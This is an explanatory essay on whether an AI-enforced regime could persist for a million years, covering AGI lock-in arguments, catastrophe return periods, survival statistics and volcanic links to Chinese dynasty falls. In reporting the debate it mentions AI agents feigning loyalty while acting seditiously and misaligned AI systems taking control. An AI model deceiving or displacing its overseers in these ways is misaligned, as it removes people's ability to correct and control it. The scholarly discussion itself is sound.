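# Could a regime run by AI survive a million years of natural catastrophes?

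## What is the claim, and what would count as a regime surviving?

Lock-in is the point after which some feature of society's long-term future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. No government has ever reached it. The Nazi regime lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. Over the last two decades, a small number of philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether advanced AI could make lock-in possible. Governments fall because rulers die and their successors think differently, soldiers and officials stop obeying, or neighbours invade. If AI systems reliably did the work of soldiers and officials, most of those causes might disappear. The government would still face asteroids, volcanoes, ice ages and epidemics, and a million years is long enough for rare, very large ones to occur.

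In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that such a government is possible. The philosopher William MacAskill, who covers the same subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best discussion of lock-in he knows of. Their case depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume AI smarter than that.

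### The argument

The argument's first step is that a government wanting to keep the same goals for a million years needs a record of them that doesn't decay and doesn't leave too much open to interpretation. Writing does badly at settling new cases. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas raised by later technologies, because they didn't write down enough. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds instead, either as whole-brain emulations (computer copies of particular people's brains) or as AI systems that had spent a long time learning from the founders how they would want hard cases settled.

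A stored mind is a file, and keeping several copies protects it against the loss of any one. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping between checks, and at each check a program resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 checks. With five, it is wrong in about 1 of every 100,000, and each further pair cuts the rate again by a large factor. Computation can be protected in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* operations then needs roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is feasible even when *w* is huge. All of this assumes that errors strike the copies independently. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy every bit at once, so the copies need to be far apart.

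A perfect record of the regime's goals is no use unless something acts on it. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for a government seeking lock-in than for a company racing its competitors. The government would need only human-level systems. It could ban unaligned systems, so its own wouldn't have to outperform them, and it could spend as much time and money on testing as it liked. Its founders might also accept imperfect alignment, since one imperfect handover to an AI system could serve their values better than many imperfect handovers between human generations.

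Another threat is value drift, a gradual and unintended change in the goals a system pursues. An AI system that works in the world has to learn, and learning could shift its goals even if error correction ensures that the hardware copies every bit correctly. The proposed safeguards are mostly institutional. The government could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among copies with slightly different histories. For especially hard cases, it could boot up the original system and consult it. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, the government could shield them from it, and at the extreme it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

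MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a more concrete version, in which a world power wants to make a constitution permanent. The power aligns an AGI to the constitution and gives it authority over the army and police, which are themselves AI systems and robots. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) in several places, and reloads the original to check whether the working systems have strayed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

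Finnveden and colleagues imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and as many AI systems aligned with its goals as it needs. It could copy the resources, information and AI systems it would need to rebuild, and spread them across the Earth and eventually other planets. An earthquake that flattened a data centre would destroy only one copy. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack on all the copies could stop the institution from rebuilding.

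### Conditions and confidence

The claim depends on several demanding conditions. AGI must exist, and someone must have solved alignment, at least in its easier form. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and equip it to defend itself, and the institution must aim to keep its dominance. Without worldwide backing, foreign rivals become a concern again, and it matters whether a disaster hits one state harder than another.

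The alignment condition is disputed. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, because an AI agent can only simulate loyalty to a party or nation and may act seditiously, while the same technology leaves large numbers of citizens redundant and disaffected. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) disagree in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that a regime would find it significantly easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. Neither side has evidence about AGI itself, and the dissent relies on the premise that these systems will turn out to be unalignable, which is the point in dispute. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge, which would be a change of regime even without a natural catastrophe.

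The storage of goals and the defence against disruption seem solid to them. They are somewhat less sure that the goals would be pursued faithfully, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a civilization could last that long in complete stagnation, and one willing to give up growth and new technology should find it fairly easy to keep its values. Trillions of years would require space travel, no unfavourable discoveries in physics and no stronger alien civilization. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they give 20% as a lower bound on the probability.

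Stagnation, though, could leave a regime vulnerable to natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues note that a government which froze its technology too early might never be able to leave the Earth. It might also never gain any other defence that it hadn't yet built. The million-year claim therefore needs a government that stops developing technology only after its defences are in place, and then keeps them in working order over long periods in which it hardly ever uses them.

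All of this concerns what is feasible, and estimates of what is likely are much lower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of permanent totalitarian rule at about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His figure rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. Both sources admit these are guesses, and Caplan's minimum of a thousand years is only a thousandth of the million years considered here.

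If a regime has the same small risk of ending every year, from all causes combined, that risk has to be about 1 in 1.4 million for even odds of lasting a million years, and about 1 in 9.5 million for 90% odds. Recorded history is far too short to reveal rates this low, so the case has to rest on arguments about how the regime would work.

The risk needn't be that low at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, uses those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. This reasoning seems to suit natural disasters fairly well, because the largest ones are so rare that a young regime would probably have time to prepare.

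<!-- Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "That reasoning suits natural disasters rather well, because the largest ones are so rare that a young regime would probably have time to prepare." -->

### Why disasters stand apart from rebels

Finnveden and colleagues treat natural disasters separately from rebels, rival powers and other "non-aligned actors", and the defences do differ. Asteroids don't target particular sites or adapt to defences, so keeping copies far apart protects them. Rebels can find out where the copies are, wait, and strike them together, so ten sites that would fail independently in earthquakes would not fail independently in a planned attack. The proposed defence against people is overwhelming force plus surveillance, which would take few resources once loyal AI systems far outnumbered everyone else. For natural disasters, the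 paper proposes spare copies, energy sources that don't need the sun, and in the long run settlements in space.

Because the arguments about disasters and rebels are separate, neither covers a disaster that ends the institution's dominance and gives rebels a chance. The argument about disasters assumes an institution that is stable unless something outside disturbs it, and the argument about rebels assumes uncontested dominance.

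Finnveden and colleagues also leave natural disasters off their list of what destabilised past states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete. MacAskill grants that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, but he dismisses the problem in one sentence, arguing that an advanced society could predict and manage almost any such risk.

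### What counts as surviving

A regime is a set of rulers or ruling goals together with the means of enforcing them. It survives for as long as it enforces the same goals over the same population, even if its capital, borders or individual rulers change. If an impact destroys half of the AI systems and spare copies elsewhere resume the same work, the regime has survived.

Whether a regime has survived then depends largely on what its goals were. One goal that Finnveden and colleagues think an AI system could preserve is that people keep making civilization's decisions democratically. If that is the goal, a population that votes in a new economic system after a huge volcanic eruption has changed its policy but kept its regime. The same change would end the regime if its constitution prescribed the economic system.

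A catastrophe can have four outcomes for a regime. The regime may continue to enforce the same goals. Others may replace it by revolt, coup or conquest and enforce different goals. The regime may change from within, if the AI systems or the people who direct them drop some of the old goals or come to interpret them differently. This change is easy to miss because no one seizes power, and the stored goals are hardest to interpret in unfamiliar situations such as a catastrophe. Finally, the regime may perish along with everyone it ruled.

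| Outcome | Do people survive? | Are the old goals still in force? | Regime change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replaced | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alters itself | Yes | Only in part, or no | Yes |
| Perishes with everyone | No | No | No, since no new rulers follow |

The table badly fits the case of an AI institution that needed nothing from humans and kept running after a disaster killed them all. Its regime would have ended because its population was gone, but its machinery and goals would remain.

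Survival in this sense is narrower than lock-in. For Finnveden and colleagues, lock-in happens when uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future drops sharply. Forethought's essay gives an example where the government changes dramatically but lock-in has still occurred, because which country came out on top made a permanent difference. *Here Are The Pathways* uses a looser definition, which requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A regime could easily meet that standard and still fall to the first very large eruption.

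The death of everyone shouldn't count as an escape from a bad regime either. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization is intact but locked into a terrible form. In a passage reproduced in an older edition of the 80,000 Hours profile, he adds that a dystopia which lasted until outside forces destroyed humanity would still be an existential catastrophe. If the dystopia ended and left all of humanity's chances open, it would be a dark age. Ord's test is what can follow the regime, so it needn't last millions of years to qualify. Philosophers don't all use the term his way, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds no uniform account of what makes an event an existential catastrophe.

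Ord's division also separates the survival of a species, of a civilization and of a regime, and evidence about one doesn't settle the others. Finnveden and colleagues cite his estimate that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk this century of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. At a constant rate, that is about 1 in a million per year, which would give humanity a 37% chance of getting through a million years. The risk to a regime could be far higher, because states have fallen many times while the species was in no danger. For a state run by AI systems, the risk could also be lower, because they don't need food.

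The fate of civilization can also differ from the fate of the human species. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, some other species would eventually build a civilization. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction, so people could outlive the institutions that governed them. A regime's long record of surviving local disasters also doesn't show that it could survive a global one. A state hit by an earthquake can draw on the regions the earthquake missed, but after a global disaster there may be no such regions.

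## How often would global catastrophes strike in a million years?

A regime that lasted a million years would probably live through dozens of supereruptions, about ten ice ages and one or two impacts by asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It would very probably not face an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. These estimates come from dividing a million years by each disaster's return period, which is the average time between events of at least a given size.

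| Hazard | Return period (years) | Expected number in a million years | Kind of damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity | Very roughly 500 | About 2,000 | Deaths and disorder; machines stay intact |
| Extreme solar storm | Very roughly 1,000–2,000 | 500–1,000 | Satellites, perhaps power grids |
| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000–24,000 | 42–91 | Mostly regional |
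| Supereruption | 17,000 (range 5,200–48,000) | 59 (range 21–190) | A region buried in ash; possibly years of worldwide cold |
| Glacial cycle | About 100,000 | About 10 | Slow growth of ice sheets, lower seas |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 570,000–660,000 | 1.5–1.7 | Regional destruction, perhaps global cooling |
| Flood basalt | 20–32 million | 0.03–0.05 | Very long eruptions, linked to mass extinctions |
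| Asteroid over 5 km | About 33 million | 0.03 | Global darkness, failure of photosynthesis |
| Nearby supernova | About 100 million | 0.01 | Loss of much of the ozone layer |
| Gamma-ray burst | About 170 million | 0.006 | Loss of much of the ozone layer |
| Asteroid over 10 km | 250–500 million | 0.002–0.004 | Mass extinction |

None of these rows gives the chance that a regime would fall. They show how often it would be tested.

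### Where the rates come from

Estimates are most reliable for asteroid impacts, because astronomers can count the asteroids now passing near the Earth. They correct the count for objects too dark or distant to see, then multiply by the chance that any one object hits. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of these objects, estimates that about 830 are more than a kilometre wide and that one of this size hits the Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average. For objects over 140 metres, the average interval is 19,000 to 24,000 years.

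Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated a shorter interval with a more direct method. They followed the orbits of five million simulated objects for 150 years and found three that hit the Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 real objects over 140 metres, that is one impact about every 11,000 years. One more hit would have made the interval about 8,000 years, and one fewer about 17,000, so a factor of two between the estimates isn't surprising.

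Estimates of how often asteroids over 10 km wide, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, hit the Earth used to differ much more. Models of how asteroids escape from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter implied 0.5 to 1 impact per billion years, while counts of asteroids near the Earth implied about 7. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, traced the gap to the mistaken assumption that large asteroids have the same impact probability as small ones. Large asteroids leave the belt by different routes, end up on different orbits and are about half as likely to hit the Earth. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, estimated 2 to 4 impacts per billion years. Even at 7 per billion years, the chance of an impact in a million years is only 0.7%,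 so the disagreement matters little for a regime.

These are long-run averages, and the risk over the next century is lower. Surveys have already found most of the kilometre-wide asteroids, and Nugent and colleagues note that no object discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. These findings don't rule out impacts over a million years, because new asteroids keep arriving from the main belt and nobody can calculate orbits that far ahead.

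Supereruptions matter more, and their rate is harder to estimate. They are volcanic eruptions of magnitude 8 or more, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) estimated that one occurs every 45,000 to 714,000 years on average. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) lowered the estimate to 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000.

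The two teams treated gaps in the record differently. Geologists find fewer traces of eruptions the further back they look, because erosion and later deposits destroy or hide them. Mason and colleagues used 42 supereruptions from the past 36 million years, and any missing ones would make the return period look too long. Rougier and colleagues started from 1,379 eruptions of all sizes in the past 100,000 years. For each size, they kept only the period for which the record looked complete, which was about the last 2,000 years for most sizes. They then fitted a smooth curve of frequency against magnitude, so the many smaller eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the few very large ones.

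The result depends heavily on that curve. Only four recorded eruptions from the past 100,000 years fall between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the curve implies that about eight more remain unidentified. Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that eight seems high, but they think the gaps in the record are long enough to include that many.

Ice cores offer a partial check on Rougier's curve, because large eruptions leave spikes of sulphate in polar ice. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted the spikes in a core from Dome C in Antarctica. Spikes matching eruptions of about magnitude 6.5 or more occurred 3.4 times per thousand years. The curve gives 2.75, and the difference is well within the curve's margin of error. The comparison at magnitude 7 is less clear, because the paper gives two rates. Its discussion gives 0.78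 eruptions per thousand years, which fits the curve, but its abstract gives 75 eruptions in 200,000 years, about half that rate.

The ice core can't show how often magnitude 8 eruptions happen, because its spikes reflect the sulphur that reached Antarctica, not the mass of rock thrown out. The largest eruption of the past 100,000 years was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, but the largest spike that could be Toba's ranks only sixteenth in the core. Some of the 59 supereruptions might therefore cool the world less than a smaller eruption richer in sulphur would, so we can't count volcanic winters (years of cold and dim sunlight caused by sulphate in the atmosphere) by counting supereruptions.

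*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives figures for several rarer hazards. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years, begin once every 20 to 32 million years. The chance of at least one flood basalt, nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from a distant stellar explosion) in a million years is about 5 or 6%. The Sun's slow brightening is a problem on an even longer timescale.

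Ice ages are the only hazard in the table that follows a timetable. In *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles*, Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025) found that over the past 900,000 years the cycles followed slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt closely enough to look largely predictable. A regime could predict an ice age thousands of years ahead, although carbon dioxide from human activity may delay the next one. The regime would still have to cope with ice sheets over much of northern America and Europe and seas more than 100 metres lower.

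The entries for pandemics and solar storms are rough guesses from history. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century, the Black Death in the fourteenth and the influenza of 1918 each killed something like 1% of humanity or more. Three such pandemics in about 1,500 years is one every 500 years, though this count leaves out the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas. The past rate may also be a poor guide because cities, travel and medicine have changed so much. Tree rings hold spikes of radioactive carbon from several solar storms in the past 15,000 years that were far stronger than any scientists have measured directly. All of them happened before any society depended on electricity.

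### The chance of a quiet period

If disasters strike independently and at a constant average rate, the chance that none occurs in *t* years is exp(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the return period. If *t* is divided into *n* short steps, the chance of a disaster in each step is about *t*/(*nT*). The chance that all *n* steps are quiet is then about (1 − *t*/(*nT*))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*t*/*T*) as the steps get shorter. When *t* equals *T*, the chance is exp(−1), or about 37%. For a hazard with a 17,000-year return period, more than a third of all 17,000-year stretches will therefore have no disaster, and others will have more than one.

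Applied to supereruptions, with the range of return periods from the old and new estimates, the formula gives these chances of seeing none:

| Return period (years) | No supereruption in 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | In a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,200 | 83% | 15% | Effectively zero |
| 17,000 | 94% | 56% | Effectively zero |
| 48,000 | 98% | 81% | About 1 in a billion |
| 714,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 25% |

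A regime could plausibly spend its first thousand years preparing for a supereruption without meeting one. Over a million years, it couldn't expect to avoid them all unless the true rate is near the bottom of the range Mason and colleagues thought possible. With 59 supereruptions to come, a regime would need a chance of less than about 1 in 560 of falling to each one to have a 90% chance of surviving them all. If it faced 2,000 pandemics, it would need a chance of less than about 1 in 19,000 of falling to each one to have the same 90% chance.

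The constant rate is an assumption. Wolff's ice core supports it for 200,000 years, since the cumulative count of eruptions rises in a nearly straight line through two glacial cycles. Rougier and colleagues doubt that it holds over many millions of years. The 36-million-year record includes two "flare-ups", periods of unusually frequent giant eruptions, which suggests that slow shifts in the Earth's plates change the rate. A million years lies between these two timescales, and nobody has a complete record of that length.

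### What humanity's survival so far shows

A list of hazards can't include the ones nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at how long humans have already survived. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes have had a constant extinction rate of *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*μt*). A high rate would make such long survival very improbable, so the record rules out a high combined rate from all natural causes, known or unknown.

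The highest extinction rate that fits with human survival so far depends on how much luck one is willing to assume. At a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a rate that high almost certainly ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so they consider it likely but not guaranteed that the true rate is lower. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years. Applying the one-in-ten standard to that longer record gives a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 870,000 a year.

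These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. A rate of one in a hundred million a year would also fit the record. Over a million years, even the strictest bound is loose, since a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would give about a 68% chance of extinction.

Other evidence suggests rates below the ceilings, though not always far below. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, while others range from 0.02 to 0.4. Among hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives), the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, so about half didn't reach a million years. Some probably died out because of our own lineage rather than a natural disaster. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million.

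Very little of this applies to governments. For nearly all of those 200,000 years there were no states, so a disaster that would destroy every state on Earth could have struck many times without ending the species. The people who lived through Toba were foragers who didn't depend on power stations. A state run by AI systems would need electricity, working computers and the means to repair them. The clearest case is an extreme solar storm. The human record contains no evidence about what one would do to machines, because people had no electrical networks until the nineteenth century.

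Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limits also apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Some risks may have risen, since modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. They show that for a natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

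Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, set a much lower upper limit on the rate of a narrower class of events, those that would leave the Earth permanently lifeless. Their most exotic example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If such events were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because few regions of space would stay intact for long. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilizing events strike a given planet less than once in about 1.1 billion years.

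The chance of a natural catastrophe that permanently ends life is then below 0.1% over the next million years. But this limit excludes every natural catastrophe from which life could recover, including the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A supereruption could therefore end a regime without contradicting the limit.

### Ten thousand centuries at Ord's estimate

At Ord's rate, each century has a 99.99% chance of passing without an existential catastrophe, so the chance of getting through all 10,000 centuries in a million years is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. This is the same exp(−1) as before, because existential catastrophes at this rate have a return period of a million years.

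Ord's estimate is for the coming century, and holding it constant is a simplifying assumption. The calculation still shows that today's low natural risk isn't enough to support the million-year claim. Someone would have to reduce that risk, through measures such as asteroid deflection and climate control. A 90% chance of surviving a million years would require an average risk of about 1 in 95,000 per century, and a 99% chance about 1 in a million.

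The regime wouldn't need to reduce the risk quickly. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per century for the first 10,000 years, the chance of survival would fall by about one percentage point, and after 100,000 years it would have fallen by less than 10. This supports MacAskill's picture of a government that uses each secure period to prepare for a longer one, at least for extinction risk. The approach works less well for supereruptions, since a regime that waited 10,000 years would have a 44% chance of facing one first.

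If Ord's total of one existential catastrophe per million years from all natural causes and Rougier's rate of 59 supereruptions per million years are both right, at most about 1 supereruption in 59 is existential. Humanity would survive the other 58 or so and be able to recover, but each would still put any government through a global disaster.

### Survivorship bias

If a catastrophe had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to find its traces, so our past can make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. Philosophers call this bias the anthropic shadow. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) illustrates it with a single possible disaster. Let *P* be the chance that it happened in some past period and *Q* the chance that humans would have survived it. Given that humans exist, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that it happened at *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).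 If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the result is about 9%, so estimating the risk directly from our own past would understate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the bias exists but argue that it can't raise their ceilings much. They modelled the time it takes a species to become capable of studying its own past. If this happens by a single chance step and extinction is very frequent, the few lineages that take the step before dying out will mostly take it early, and so have short histories. A 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence against frequent extinction. In this model, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rises at worst to about 1 in 53,000, however slow the step is on average.

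The reply fails if the ability to do science takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every lineage that survived to do science would have a history at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed schedule implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. It therefore seems overconfident to claim that no human population could have reached science much sooner than ours did.

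The bias also doesn't affect the rates of most hazards in the table. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that astronomers measure the rates of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts directly, without inferring them from the Earth's survival. The supereruption rate relies on smaller eruptions that threatened nobody's existence. For a disaster that would topple governments but leave nearly everyone's ancestors alive, *Q* is close to 1 and Ćirković's formula gives almost no error.

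### Unknown hazards and mistaken reasoning

The length of human survival can rule out unknown hazards only if they strike often. A hazard that wipes out humanity every two million years on average would have a 37% chance of not having struck since *Homo* emerged, and a 39% chance of striking in the next million years. The fossil record of our genus can't rule out such a hazard, though the survival of other mammals would be evidence against it if it threatened them too.

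Astronomers have better grounds for thinking that they haven't missed a whole population of asteroids. In 1958 Ernst Öpik estimated that an object over 130 metres across hits the Earth about once in 22,000 years. Nugent and colleagues note that modern estimates for 140-metre objects are much the same, despite all the discoveries since. A large population could have escaped detection only if the surveys had shared the same blind spot throughout. Nugent and colleagues make an exception for objects from outside the solar system. They knew of two, and astronomers found a third, 3I/ATLAS, in July 2025.

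A further doubt concerns the reasoning behind the estimates. Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *A* stand for the soundness of the argument and *X* for the disaster. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A scientist who publishes a risk estimate usually reports only P(*X* given *A*), the chance of a catastrophe if the scientist's argument is sound. When that number is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens can be much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument, and a 10% chance of a sterilizing event in the next million years if it is flawed. The possible flaw then adds 0.1% to the risk, as much as their upper limit. Both inputs are invented, and 10%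 is surely too high, since the survival of the other planets and of very old stars would still be evidence against most such events. A very small estimate therefore deserves little trust on its own, though this doesn't show that the risk is large.

Such flaws do occur. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees cited the harmless history of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence that the vacuum is stable. Ćirković points out that they overlooked survivorship bias, because nobody could have observed a history in which the vacuum had decayed.

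A regime that believed its defences worked could underestimate its remaining risk. Say its engineers calculate that they have cut natural existential risk from 1 in 10,000 per century to 1 in a billion, which would leave a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster over a million years. If there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the old risk still applies, the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 160. Cutting the calculated risk by another factor of a thousand would barely change that. The regime could lower it by finding and correcting any mistake, or by adding a second defence that doesn't depend on the same calculation.

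## Have natural disasters brought down past governments, and by what routes?

Natural disasters have helped bring down governments, often ones that were already at war, short of money or unpopular. The best evidence comes from China, where dynasties fell in the decade after a volcanic eruption more often than chance would explain. Other rulers kept power through eruptions and epidemics that were just as severe, so the severity of a disaster doesn't by itself determine whether a regime survives.

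### How long states have lasted

Premodern states fell often, with or without a disaster. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis on 324 of them to estimate the risk that a state of a given age would end. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's founding and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest.

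Analyses of two databases gave similar evidence that states become more likely to end as they age. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* describes how Kemp built one of them, and the other, Seshat, covers 291 societies. But an earlier study of 42 empires, mentioned on the website Resilience, found no ageing. An empire in its hundredth year was as likely to end as one in its first.

The levelling off doesn't prove that old states stop getting weaker. If some states start out sturdier than others, the fragile ones end early and mostly sturdy ones survive. The average risk among old states can then stay flat even while each state's own risk keeps rising.

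*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (Resource, 2023) estimates that the states it covers lasted about 200 years on average, or one ending for every 200 years of rule. That rate is about 7,000 times the rate that would give a regime even odds of lasting a million years.

The curve combines all the causes that ended states, so it can't show how many ended because of natural disasters. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on what is going on inside it. Testing that idea requires dates for many disasters and many state collapses.

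### Volcanoes and Chinese dynasties

Volcanic eruptions are a good test of whether natural disasters bring down governments, because politics can't cause an eruption, whereas a government may be partly to blame for a famine or an epidemic. Scientists can also date the sulphate that eruptions leave in polar ice to within a year or two.

Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, compared 156 eruptions with the falls of 68 dynasties in and around China between 1 and 1911 CE. They counted an eruption as preceding a fall if it was dated between ten years before the fall and two years after it. They included the two years after to allow for dating errors. By this count, at least one eruption preceded 62 of the 68 falls.

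Chance could explain much of that pattern. An eruption occurred about every 12 years on average, so if eruptions came at random, about 65% of all 13-year windows would contain at least one. About 44 of the 68 falls would then have an eruption in their window by chance alone.

To allow for this, Gao and colleagues assigned the 68 falls random dates within the same period, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted the eruptions near each fall. Only about 1 in 2,000 of these random sets had as many eruptions per fall as the real dates did. The result held when they used narrower windows. Eruptions from 11 to 25 years before a fall had no significant link to it, so any effect of eruptions on dynasties seems to have come within a decade.

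The likely mechanism is a bad harvest. An eruption can cool the summer and weaken the monsoon, so farmers may get cold and drought in the same growing season, sometimes for several years.

The test has some weak points. Historians disagree about the dates of 44 of the 68 falls, and Gao and colleagues used the date that most of their 56 authorities gave. They dated the Ming dynasty's fall to 1644, when rebels captured Beijing, three years after a major eruption. Other historians prefer 1662, when the last serious claimant to the throne died, and that date would put the 1641 eruption outside the window. The falls also aren't independent. The kingdom of Min fell in 945 and the Later Jin dynasty in 946, so their windows share 12 of 13 years and one eruption can count for both.

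In some of the falls on the list, one ruling family replaced another while most officials stayed on and the economy kept running. These count as regime changes, but most people may hardly have noticed them.

Gao and colleagues then asked whether a dynasty's existing troubles mattered. As a rough measure of trouble, they used the number of battles and campaigns each year, which was available from 850 onwards and covered 25 falls. Dynasties that fell after weaker eruptions had usually been fighting a lot beforehand, while those that fell after stronger ones had often been fairly peaceful until a burst of violence in the year of the fall.

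Suppose that war and volcanic cold are separate burdens, and that a dynasty falls when the two together become too heavy. Among dynasties that fell, those with little war must then have had a lot of cold, and vice versa. No such pattern should appear in years when nothing fell. The results roughly fit this prediction. The correlation between volcanic sulphate and earlier warfare, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.41 for the dynasties that fell and −0.07 for ordinary years. However, 25 falls is a small sample, and −0.41 is the strongest of the 20 correlations calculated.

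Some dynasties fit the pattern better than others. The Yuan fell in 1368 with no eruption in its window, after the heaviest fighting in the whole sample. Min and the Later Jin had seen much less war and much more volcanic sulphate. An eruption in Iceland in 939 may be one reason they fell. *The Eldgjá eruption* notes that Chinese sources record unusually severe winters in the two years after it. The Ming had both heavy fighting and high volcanic sulphate.

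No Chinese dynasty fell soon after some of the largest eruptions, including Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600, Tambora in 1815 and one in 626 whose source nobody has identified. Gao and colleagues conclude that eruptions harm only dynasties that are already vulnerable to them, and they reject the idea that climate alone can explain a dynasty's fall.

### Failed floods in Ptolemaic Egypt

Revolts in Egypt provide a similar test. The Ptolemies, a Greek dynasty, ruled Egypt from 305 to 30 BCE, when its harvests depended almost entirely on the Nile's summer flood. Most of that water fell as monsoon rain on the Ethiopian highlands, and volcanic eruptions can weaken the monsoon.

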